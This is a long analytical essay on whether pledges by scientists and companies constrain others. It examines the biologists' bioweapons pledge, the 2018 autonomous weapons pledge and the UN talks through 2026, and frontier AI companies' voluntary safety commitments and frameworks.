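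There is no good evidence that the pledge left any military laboratory short of staff or caused a university to refuse a contract. As with the boycott of Star Wars research, many signers may never have wanted the work. Foreign signatures would have been even harder to interpret, because a scientist in a secret programme could have signed to make his institute look innocent.

The organisers may have expected more from the appeal for verification, since the 800 or more American signatories could strengthen a diplomatic proposal even if none of them had ever considered military work. Governments negotiated over verification during the 1990s, but in July 2001 the United States refused to support a protocol that would have added monitoring to the treaty. Wampler reports that the administration doubted whether anyone could verify compliance and worried about exposing defensive research and companies'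 confidential information.

Congress was meanwhile considering a bill against biological weapons, which President George H. W. Bush signed in May 1990. The law made developing or possessing them a crime for everyone under American jurisdiction, including people who had refused to sign a pledge. The pledge campaign may have helped draw attention to the bill, but the treaty had obliged the United States to pass such a law since 1975. Meselson relied on that obligation in his statement supporting the bill and did not mention the pledge.

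His testimony also shows how well the Soviet Union had kept its programme secret. On 1 May 1990 he told the House committee that, to the best of his knowledge, no nation possessed a stockpile of biological weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, had defected in 1989 and described the programme to British and American intelligence officers, but the public did not know about it. One of the world's best-informed campaigners therefore had no reason to press the country with the largest programme.

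### What counts as defensive research

The Army could have accepted almost all of the biologists' pledge, because it said that its research was defensive and that it was not developing weapons. Some signatories thought that this research brought the development of weapons closer.

The dispute goes back to Nixon's decision. The order that carried it out limited biological research to defensive purposes, but added that this "does not preclude research into those offensive aspects" needed to plan a defence. Wright points out that, under the order, whether research was allowed depended on its motive instead of on what it produced. Two laboratories could do the same experiment, and only the one whose directors meant to build a weapon would have broken the rule. An inspector can examine a laboratory's equipment and records, but cannot easily establish what its directors intend.

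Supporters of the Army's position made the serious argument that a country cannot design masks, detectors or vaccines against an attack without knowing what it might look like. A Department of the Army document quotes an official who argued, when the American programme was starting, that "no proper defense can be prepared without a thorough study of means of offense". But he also thought that American reprisals might be possible, and he preferred to give the work to a civilian agency, partly so that the public would not suspect the War Department of planning to use such weapons. Within a few years the programme had become explicitly offensive in purpose, although it remained secret.

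Wald, a Nobel laureate on the committee's board, called the defensive label a common "ploy" for winning public acceptance of weapons. He argued that no country would spread a disease without first immunising its own people, so a vaccine could be a preparation for attack. That is true of some vaccines, but a country that expects to be attacked would want the same vaccine, so a vaccine project alone is not proof of offensive intent. Other evidence would be more useful, including whether the researchers publish their results, how much material they produce and whether they also work on ways to deliver it.

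Suppose a biologist who has signed the pledge is offered Army money to develop a vaccine. She can accept in good conscience if she believes the Army, since she would not knowingly be helping to develop a weapon. A colleague who has signed the same text can refuse because he thinks the results will help weapons designers. Neither would clearly have broken the pledge. If it had ruled out all military funding, or all classified work, others could have checked whether signatories kept it. But signatories would have had to give up research that many people considered valuable, and fewer might have signed.

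The Soviet Union also called its programme defensive. Biopreparat did some genuine defensive research alongside its work on weapons. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had broken the treaty, later Russian officials returned to claiming that the whole programme had been defensive. If intentions are the test, a government can make that claim as long as it controls the evidence of its intentions.

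### What the record can show about a secret programme

The best evidence that a pledge constrained a secret programme would be an internal document, such as a memo reporting that biologists had refused posts because of it, or a plan that leaders had cut because they trusted a rival's restraint. The American archives contain something close to this, with records that Laird worried about criticism and that science advisers recommended renunciation. Historians can therefore say that scientists had some influence in 1969, though they disagree about how much.

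The equivalent papers for the Soviet programme remain secret, and Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the offensive work. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, searched the Russian archives for a 1967 decree on chemical and biological warfare and found only a reference to it in an index of closed files. Other researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners about their strategy between 1990 and 1993, but the two resulting volumes do not contain the word "biological".

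Most of what historians know about the Soviet programme comes from scientists who defected or spoke after the Soviet Union collapsed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen of them, who could describe their own laboratories and what the KGB told them but had not taken part in the decisions of the Politburo or the General Staff. Zilinskas had earlier noted that such testimony covers only the ostensibly civilian part of the programme, while the larger military part stayed closed. The 1999 overview *Nuclear blindness* still raised the question of what had happened to the thousands of people who had worked for Biopreparat.

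None of the published accounts seems to credit a Western pledge with stopping, delaying or shrinking any Soviet project. The military archives are closed, so a small effect could have escaped notice, but a large one is unlikely. The programme grew for most of the two decades after Nixon renounced biological weapons, and as far as is known, its advocates cited American restraint only to say they did not believe in it.

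Insiders did the most to expose the Soviet programme. Pasechnik defected in 1989 and Kanadjan Alibekov, a senior deputy director of Biopreparat, in 1992, and together they gave Western governments enough information to confront Moscow. Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive work in 1992, but the defence ministry kept its own biological institutes running and closed to outsiders.

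## The autonomous weapons pledge and the behaviour of states

Governments have developed autonomous weapons much more openly than the Soviet Union developed biological ones. Armed forces announce programmes, companies show prototypes at arms fairs, and diplomats have discussed the weapons in Geneva since 2014. This openness makes it easier to check whether disapproval from AI researchers has changed what states say about these weapons or what they build.

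### How stigma could reach an army

People who signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons wanted to do more than abstain. In the text that the Future of Life Institute published, they called "stigmatizing and preventing such an arms race" a high priority. Stigma could constrain an army in four steps:

1. Researchers who understand the technology publicly call the weapon unacceptable.
2. Voters, journalists and friendly governments repeat that judgement.
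3. Governments that keep the weapon pay a political price. Allies might refuse to host it, for example, or legislators might cut its budget.
4. Some of those governments decide that the weapon is not worth the price, and limit it or give it up.

Each step would leave different evidence. Signatures are enough to show the first. The second would appear in parliamentary debates and UN votes, especially if politicians cited the researchers. If the third occurred, governments would probably hide their programmes or make excuses for them, and some would lose sales or allies' cooperation. Evidence of the fourth would be a cancelled project, or a requirement for human approval that commanders had not wanted. A campaign can achieve the first two without the others, since a government that loses a UN vote can keep its weapons.

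### Two letters and a pledge

In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), AI and robotics researchers warned that if any major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, the weapons would become cheap enough to reach terrorists and dictators. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". More than 1,500 researchers had signed when the letter was released in July, according to Communications of the ACM (2015). By January 2016, 3,037 had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups.

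Two years later, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries wrote to the governments discussing autonomous weapons at the UN, IEEE Spectrum reported. In *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), they offered their engineers' technical advice. A press release said they wanted a ban, but Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious.

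Both letters asked governments to act. In July 2018, Conn reported, more than 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries pledged that they themselves would take no part in lethal autonomous weapons, from development to use, and would not support others' work on them.

The pledge has since collected 5,218 signatures, less than a sixth of the 34,378 on the 2015 letter. The letter had a three-year start and more publicity, but people may also be slower to promise something than to request it. Many who signed the pledge probably gave up nothing, because researchers who already had no interest in building such weapons were the most likely to sign. The 2015 signatories had written that "most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons".

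An individual's signature also doesn't bind companies they start later. Elon Musk signed the pledge in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. In 2026, xAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems.

### What the definition leaves out

At the launch, Conn described autonomous weapons as able to "identify, target, and kill a person" without anyone making the final decision to use lethal force. Whether a weapon fits this description depends on what counts as making that decision.

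| System | What a person decides | Does the pledge cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Each target and the moment of attack | No |
| Drone that completes an attack by itself after jamming cuts its radio link | The target | Probably not |
| Software that proposes people to strike | Whether to approve each strike, perhaps within seconds | Not if the approval counts as the final decision |
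| Gun that automatically shoots down missiles | When to switch it on | No, because it only defends against other weapons |
| Drone that searches an area for radar stations | The area and the time | Unclear, because its target is equipment but its attack may kill the crew |
| Drone that searches an area for soldiers | The area and the time | Yes |

An engineer could keep the pledge while doing much of the work needed to build an autonomous weapon. Software that follows a tank after a pilot has chosen it must recognise the tank from different angles, steer the drone towards it and cope with smoke or trees. A drone that finds its own tanks needs the same abilities, plus permission to pursue a tank that no pilot has chosen. A military customer could grant that permission without the engineer's help.

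The promise not to "support" development might cover such work, but the text does not specify how close the connection must be. It could be read strictly enough to stop signatories from publishing research on image recognition, or loosely enough to let them sell an army nearly everything needed to build an autonomous weapon.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind people. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

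The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to take up autonomous weapons in 2013, so the later open letters cannot have started the talks. Toby Walsh, who helped organise the 2015 letter, said it was meant to "help move the UN talks along". In December 2016, the parties agreed to begin formal discussions, and 19 of them already wanted a ban, according to the Future of Life Institute. By April 2018 the number was 26, and the institute's list later reached 30. Most of the governments that endorsed a ban therefore did so before the pledge appeared in July 2018, though the letters may have influenced some of them.

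In 2021 the United States, Japan and other countries blocked progress towards binding rules, The Japan Times (2021) reported. Supporters then also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, with American support. The second passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In December 2025 another passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records. This time the United States voted against, as did Russia and Israel.

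The resolutions these majorities supported did not restrict any weapon. In the 2025 text, states asked the parties in Geneva to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called the text's approach modest and regretted that it contained no demand for immediate negotiations.

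Fewer states supported the next step, opening negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch reported that 76 did by September 2026. They included 70 parties to the convention, which is a majority of the parties but far short of a consensus.

The parties met for a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the conference's main proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put all the proposal's operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday night, supporters replaced the protocol with an "instrument" that would have binding and non-binding elements, and then dropped the mention of binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed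 to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by 3.30 both had been removed.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that they will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion.

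The pressure to compromise seems to have fallen mainly on the states that wanted rules for autonomous weapons. If the weapons carried a strong stigma, the states defending them should have felt the most pressure. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports a Brazilian diplomat's account that countries wanting rules softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Leaving without an agreement was easier for Russia and the United States to accept than for Ireland or Brazil.

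### What the five governments say

The United States mostly wants each state to impose its own controls under the existing laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines at the November conference. It partly objects to international regulation of AI in general. It opposed a related resolution, explaining that it feared the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). It had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, before President Trump returned to office.

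Russia also argues that existing law covers autonomous weapons, and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Israel has long made the same legal argument, adding that more precise weapons could spare civilians. That could be true of a machine that identifies targets better than a frightened soldier does. But each weapon would need testing to show whether it is more accurate, and a treaty could require such tests.

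The Future of Life Institute lists China among the states that endorsed a ban, but in April 2018 China backed a ban only on using fully autonomous weapons, not on developing them. In a position paper that month, it also defined the weapons narrowly. Among other criteria, they had to be impossible to stop once started and able to teach themselves to exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not switch off, so China could support banning it without giving up anything it was likely to build. China abstained in the December 2025 vote.

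Ukraine has the most urgent military reason to want autonomy. Russian jamming cuts the radio links between drones and their pilots, but a drone that can finish an attack by itself is still useful without a link. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, called fully autonomous killer drones a "logical and inevitable next step". Ukraine did not vote against the 2025 resolution or abstain on it, but a government can support talks about future rules while developing a weapon it needs now.

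None of the five states has described its position as a response to the researchers' pledge. The United States and Russia also show little embarrassment in their arguments. Both present a treaty as unnecessary or harmful, whereas a government that felt strongly stigmatised might deny having such weapons at all.

### Researchers among other campaigners

Researchers helped start the campaign, but others did most of its diplomatic work. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Austria introduced the General Assembly resolutions. In October 2026 an Ireland-led coalition of 50 states proposed 25 days of negotiations for 2027. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has pressed governments for binding rules. It also cited regional initiatives in 2023, including a conference in Luxembourg and a declaration endorsed by Ibero-American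 heads of state.

Researchers got some of the campaign's language from others. The British group Article 36 was promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, two years before researchers used it in their letter.

Campaigners found the researchers' names useful. A report by the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) mentions "thousands of AI professionals" alongside the ICRC and the majority of states that wanted new rules. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road*, Stop Killer Robots lists technology experts after 90 states, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC. Such lists do not show that any government changed its mind because experts had signed something.

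The campaigns in Belgium and Australia are roughly comparable. Belgian AI researchers published an open letter in December 2017, and the following July their parliament passed a resolution urging the government to support a ban. Belgium was one of seven states that led the push for a treaty in November 2026. Australian researchers had written to their prime minister a month before the Belgian letter, but Australia did not endorse a ban. The Belgian letter may well have helped, since the timing fits and legislators could cite it as expert opinion. But Belgium had also been an early opponent of landmines and cluster bombs, while Australia is a close military ally of the United States. Researchers may have had the most influence on governments that already leaned their way.

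### Human control on paper and in battle

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, before any of the letters. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it required senior officials to review certain types of these weapons before development and again before armed forces could use them. The January 2023 revision kept the phrase about human judgment and added requirements about AI.

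The directive probably affects how American engineers design and test weapons, but the pledge cannot have caused it, because the directive came more than five years earlier. The revision could reflect later criticism, though it kept the main standard. American officials have also said that the appropriate level of judgement varies, and that human judgement need not mean manual control. Under that reading, an officer who chooses the area, time and type of target could satisfy the policy without seeing each target.

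States now broadly agree on wording. The expert report they adopted in September 2026, with Russia and the United States accepting it, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch reports that those two states and others insisted on weakening the text. The final version left out references to design and development, and to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Those deletions matter because engineers' decisions do much to determine how far a soldier can control a weapon. An operator cannot judge an attack well if she cannot predict or understand what the weapon will do.

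Meanwhile, autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that any had killed someone that way. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. By August 2026 the ICRC considered autonomous weapons "already a reality" (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies were deploying them in Ukraine.

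The scale of autonomous weapons use is much harder to establish. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, treats the drones in several current wars as autonomous weapons and quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. But many of those drones have pilots, so this figure is weak evidence of how often machines choose their own targets. Observers usually cannot tell from a video whether a person or a program selected the target, and the same drone may be able to work either way.

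Armed forces still pursue autonomy openly. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In October 2026 it set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Not all of these systems are weapons, and the Pentagon says that its policy on human judgement applies to those that are. Still, a government would be unlikely to put "autonomous" in the name of a command if autonomous weapons were doing it serious political harm.

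The holdouts use the language of human control, but there is little sign that they learned it from the researchers or that it kept them from acquiring a weapon they wanted. It may have had smaller effects, such as when a programme manager who expects a review adds a way to abort an attack or restricts a drone's targets to tanks and artillery. Such choices seldom become public, and where they do, the Pentagon's own rules and the ordinary laws of war are more likely causes than the pledge.

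### The robot makers' promise

In October 2022 six companies (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree) made a narrower promise not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or help others to do so. They also said they would review customers' planned uses when possible and explore technical features that might prevent misuse. They did not object to existing weapons that governments used for defence. Unlike the 2018 pledge, theirs covered armed robots even when a person aimed and fired the weapon.

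At least one of their competitors, the American company Ghost Robotics, was already willing to work with weapons. In October 2021 it had displayed a four-legged robot carrying a rifle made by another firm. It did not join the promise, and the US Army later tested one of its robots with a gun turret. An army that Boston Dynamics turned away could therefore buy a similar machine elsewhere.

A state could also arm a signatory's product without asking the company. In 2023 US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot that appeared to be a Unitree Go1, a model that sold for a few thousand dollars. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers in a joint exercise with Cambodia using a robot dog with a rifle on its back, which observers also identified as Unitree's. Unitree says its products are for civilian use. It may not have known about either buyer, and neither case proves that it broke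 its promise.

A company can refuse a large military order or withdraw repairs and software updates. But it has little control over cheap robots that dealers resell, and an army that wants a few for an experiment does not need the maker's support. The pledge would constrain such buyers more if the companies built robots that shut down when they detected a mounted weapon. A capable military engineer might still remove that feature, and none of the six companies seems to have announced one that reliably prevents its robots from being armed.

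The companies may have had some effect on other customers. A police department or a hobbyist has less money and skill than an army, and might give up if the maker refused to help. Nobody appears to have counted such cases.

### Setting the agenda and changing the weapons

Someone who thinks the researchers made a difference can argue as follows. Before 2015 diplomats could dismiss autonomous weapons as science fiction. Then thousands of people who knew the technology said the weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", and newspapers around the world covered the warning. Seventeen months later the parties to the UN convention agreed to formal talks. The 2018 pledge added evidence that experts were willing, at least in principle, to give something up. By August 2026, 130 countries supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots. Even governments that oppose one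 now have to explain their position and accept texts about human control.

Most of this is plausible, but it is a stronger argument for the influence of the letters than for that of the pledge. The talks began before either, and governments had set up the formal group before the pledge. After 2018 the campaign groups, the ICRC and willing states kept pressing the issue, and from 2022 the war in Ukraine gave everyone a reason to pay attention to it. The pledge may have strengthened the campaign without being necessary to it.

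The argument that the pledge had no military effect rests on what non-signatory states did. The United States already had its policy on human judgement. Israel had been selling the Harpy, a drone that searches for radar stations and attacks them by itself, since the 1990s. Russia and Ukraine developed more autonomy when jamming made it valuable. No government is known to have cancelled or redesigned a weapon because of the pledge, and KAIST, which gave an assurance under threat of a boycott, said it had never planned autonomous weapons. Secret decisions could contradict this account, but a large effect would probably have shown in the programmes that governments advertise.

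The evidence favours the second argument when it comes to weapons and, more weakly, the first when it comes to diplomacy. Researchers probably helped to make autonomous weapons a serious subject at the UN, but they have not given the main military powers enough reason to abandon them.

That could change if the diplomacy produces a law, but earlier attempts to regulate new weapons have had mixed results. In 1899 governments banned dropping bombs from balloons for five years, when balloons were too inaccurate to be very useful. Aircraft soon made bombing practical, the major powers mostly declined to renew the ban, and by the end of the First World War they had all bombed enemy cities. No widely accepted treaty included rules to protect civilians from such attacks until 1977. In 1995 states banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, and that ban has largely held. Armies had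 other ways to do what those lasers did, but jamming gives them a strong reason to want drones that can attack without a pilot, so the history of bombing is the closer parallel.

States that want a treaty no longer have to wait for Russia. Stop Killer Robots notes that if a state proposes a protocol and at least 65 parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every country. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough if they all agreed to such a proposal. They could also negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did. Either way, the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and Israel could decline to join.

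## Frontier AI safety commitments and rival companies

Governments that stay out of a weapons treaty mostly fear other armies, while an AI company that delays a model to test it fears that a rival could skip the tests, release first and take its customers. Whether the company's promise to test restrains that rival depends on how much the rival gains by releasing first and what it risks by skipping the tests.

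### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are racing to build a model worth 10, in any unit of money. Each chooses whether to take safety precautions, which cost 2 and slow it down. If both take them, or neither does, they finish together and split the prize. If only one does, the other finishes first and takes everything. But a company that skips the precautions has a probability p of an accident that leaves it with nothing. Its expected earnings are:

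| | If the rival is safe | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 5 − 2 = 3 | −2 |
| Company races | 10(1 − p) | 5(1 − p) |

Suppose one company promises to be safe and is certain to keep its word. Its rival, which has promised nothing, can expect to earn 3 by being safe too or 10(1 − p) by racing, where p is the probability of an accident. Racing earns more whenever p is below 0.7, so the rival's managers would have a financial reason to match the promise only if they thought an accident much more likely than not.

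At p = 0.2, the rival earns 8 by racing, so a regulator would need a penalty above 5 to make safety the better choice. If the regulator caught only half of those who raced, the penalty would have to exceed 10, the entire prize.

The promise slightly weakens the rival's incentive to race rather than be safe, but it increases what the rival earns by racing. At p = 0.2, a company whose competitor is racing earns 4 by racing too and loses 2 by being safe, a difference of 6. Once the competitor promises to be safe, the company earns 8 by racing and 3 by being safe, a difference of 5.

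A conditional promise can deter a rival that an unconditional one would not. Suppose the first company promises to stay safe only as long as its rival does, and can speed up in time if the rival races. The rival can no longer win outright, so it gets 3 from staying safe and 5(1 − p) from racing, and racing is better for it only when p is below 0.4. At p = 0.5, racing would give the rival 5 against an unconditional promise but 2.5 against a conditional one, so only the conditional promise would stop it. At p = 0.2, the rival would race against either promise.

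These numbers are only illustrative, and the example makes strong assumptions. The companies meet once, know p and care only about money. A company gains nothing from its rival's accident, and neither company considers harm to the public. Customers who prefer a careful supplier would weaken the incentive to race. For example, if the faster company won only 60% of the market, it would earn 6(1 − p), and racing against a safe rival would pay only when p was below 0.5.

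In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts modelled a race between AI developers who tend to copy whichever strategies earn most. They found that punishing everyone who takes risks can do harm, because some risks are worth taking for faster progress. They then let developers choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely, with penalties only for those who broke it. These agreements led to good outcomes for society in all the short races they considered, whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalties.

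A promise without penalties does not change the payoffs in the two-company race. A company that can earn 8 by racing can sign the promise and race anyway, unless it expects to lose something when people find out.

### What the companies promised

In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to test their models, protect the weights and report what the models could do. They also promised to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other three commitments were to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, study risks to society such as discrimination, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change.

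The White House commitments first covered only models more powerful than any on the market. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House extended the commitments to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Without this change, a company some way behind the leaders could have signed even if the commitments didn't cover its next model.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 repeat all eight items of the White House commitments as "current best practices", as AGORA's copy shows, and add a promise to publish a safety framework. Seven of the 16 original Seoul signatories, including Mistral, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu, had not signed the White House commitments. These companies accepted the contents of the first pledge within ten months, though at a summit that two governments organised.

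The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Companies were to define their thresholds clearly enough to tell whether a model had crossed them. They could withhold commercially sensitive details if publishing them would do disproportionate harm. Neither pledge assigned anyone to check whether companies complied.

### Whether signatories kept the White House commitments

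In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored each of the 16 signatories on evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

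Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. These two comparisons largely overlap, because all six forum members were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average for the later group, so signing early does not explain much by itself.

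The forum may have helped its members comply, since it publishes guidance for that purpose. But four of the companies founded it in the month they signed, so they may have been the ones already investing in safety. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for what the early signatories were already doing, which would be a selection effect.

Companies scored highest on the commitments that already suited them. All 16 published information about their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated media, many because they made no models that produce sound or pictures. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, although some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

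Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only after they had made their promises, so the study cannot show whether signatories behaved better than companies that didn't sign, or whether they changed after signing. To find out, someone would have to score companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral on the same indicators and compare practices before and after July 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report what they did, partly to clarify whether the promise changed their behavior.

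### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, hoping to start a "race to the top" in which other developers would adopt similar policies. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging both. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, although he criticises Anthropic's later changes to the policy.

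Two of Anthropic's rivals published safety frameworks soon after Anthropic made its promise, though neither had made that promise themselves. This is some of the best evidence that one AI company's promise changed what its rivals did. But governments were pressing all three companies at the time. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the Seoul summit gave Google DeepMind another reason to act. Anthropic's example probably influenced the form of its rivals' frameworks more than their decision to publish them.

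By late 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed many of their gaps by making promises that others in the industry had already made.

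These scores measure how much a company has promised in writing and how firmly, not whether it keeps those promises. xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model's tests, although its framework promised to share such results. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind with 20%. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped G42 write its framework. They suggest that companies with less powerful models may find ambitious promises easier to make, because they face less pressure to carry them out.

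The frameworks are vaguest about the most demanding promise in the Seoul text, which is to hold back a model if the company cannot reduce its risks enough. Most companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate". All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. An outsider would find it hard to predict from such a framework when the company would hold back a model, or to prove afterwards that it should have.

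Six signatories had published no framework: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The study did not score the other two Seoul signatories, IBM and Samsung, or list them among those without a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed, had published none either, so among these five Chinese developers, signing made no difference to whether a company published a framework.

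### Signatories and outsiders in the Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both signatories and non-signatories of the Seoul pledge. Seven experts graded nine developers in six areas on a scale from 0 to 4.3, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Signed at Seoul? | Published a framework? | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.66 |
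| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

The seven signatories scored 1.45 on average, and the two companies that did not sign scored 0.67. But the top four signatories account for the whole gap. The other three averaged 0.62, slightly less than the companies that did not sign. xAI and Mistral signed but failed, and Mistral scored lower than DeepSeek, which did not sign.

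Z.ai and Alibaba are the most useful pair to compare, because both are large Chinese developers under the same national rules and only Z.ai signed. Their scores differ by 0.01. They received the same letter grade in five of the six areas, and Alibaba did better in the sixth, governance. This comparison gives no evidence that signing made Z.ai safer than Alibaba, though one pair proves little and Alibaba may have improved because others signed.

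The index also gives signatories a small advantage, because one of its 37 indicators is whether a company signed and carried out the Seoul commitments. Others are whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, so the reviewers had less information about them.

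The institute also campaigns on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members are prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release model weights, which let customers add the safety controls they need. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models checks the power of a few companies to decide in private what is safe. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute could not verify what companies reported about themselves. A difference in score of 0.01, or even 0.2, may therefore mean nothing, though the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

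### The Chinese industry's commitments

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a set of AI safety commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close links to China's industry ministry, organised the commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on the risks of frontier AI.

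In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the Chinese commitments resemble Western ones. If the Chinese companies were copying the Seoul pledge, then within a year it had influenced two of the most important companies that had not signed it. The timing is consistent with copying, and Zhipu, which had signed both texts, could have carried ideas from one to the other. Companies that wanted foreign customers also had a reason to match their Western competitors' promises.

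But the Chinese government had its own reasons to want safety commitments from AI companies. Its 2023 rules on generative AI already required providers to remove unlawful content, adjust the model that produced it and report to the authorities. In September 2024, three months before the companies signed, a national standards committee published an AI safety governance framework. A Chinese developer that depends on official goodwill might have signed commitments proposed by an alliance close to the ministry even if the Seoul summit had never taken place.

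The contents of the December commitments do not show whether the Chinese companies copied the less demanding half of the Seoul text or arrived at the same general list on their own. Testing models and protecting data are common practices that the companies could have taken from many sources. The most distinctive parts of the Seoul text, the danger thresholds and the promise to hold back a model that crosses them, have no equivalent in the December commitments.

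Foreign influence is easier to see in the later *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, much like the thresholds in Western frameworks. In September the standards committee published a second version of its own framework, with more emphasis on the risk of losing control of AI.

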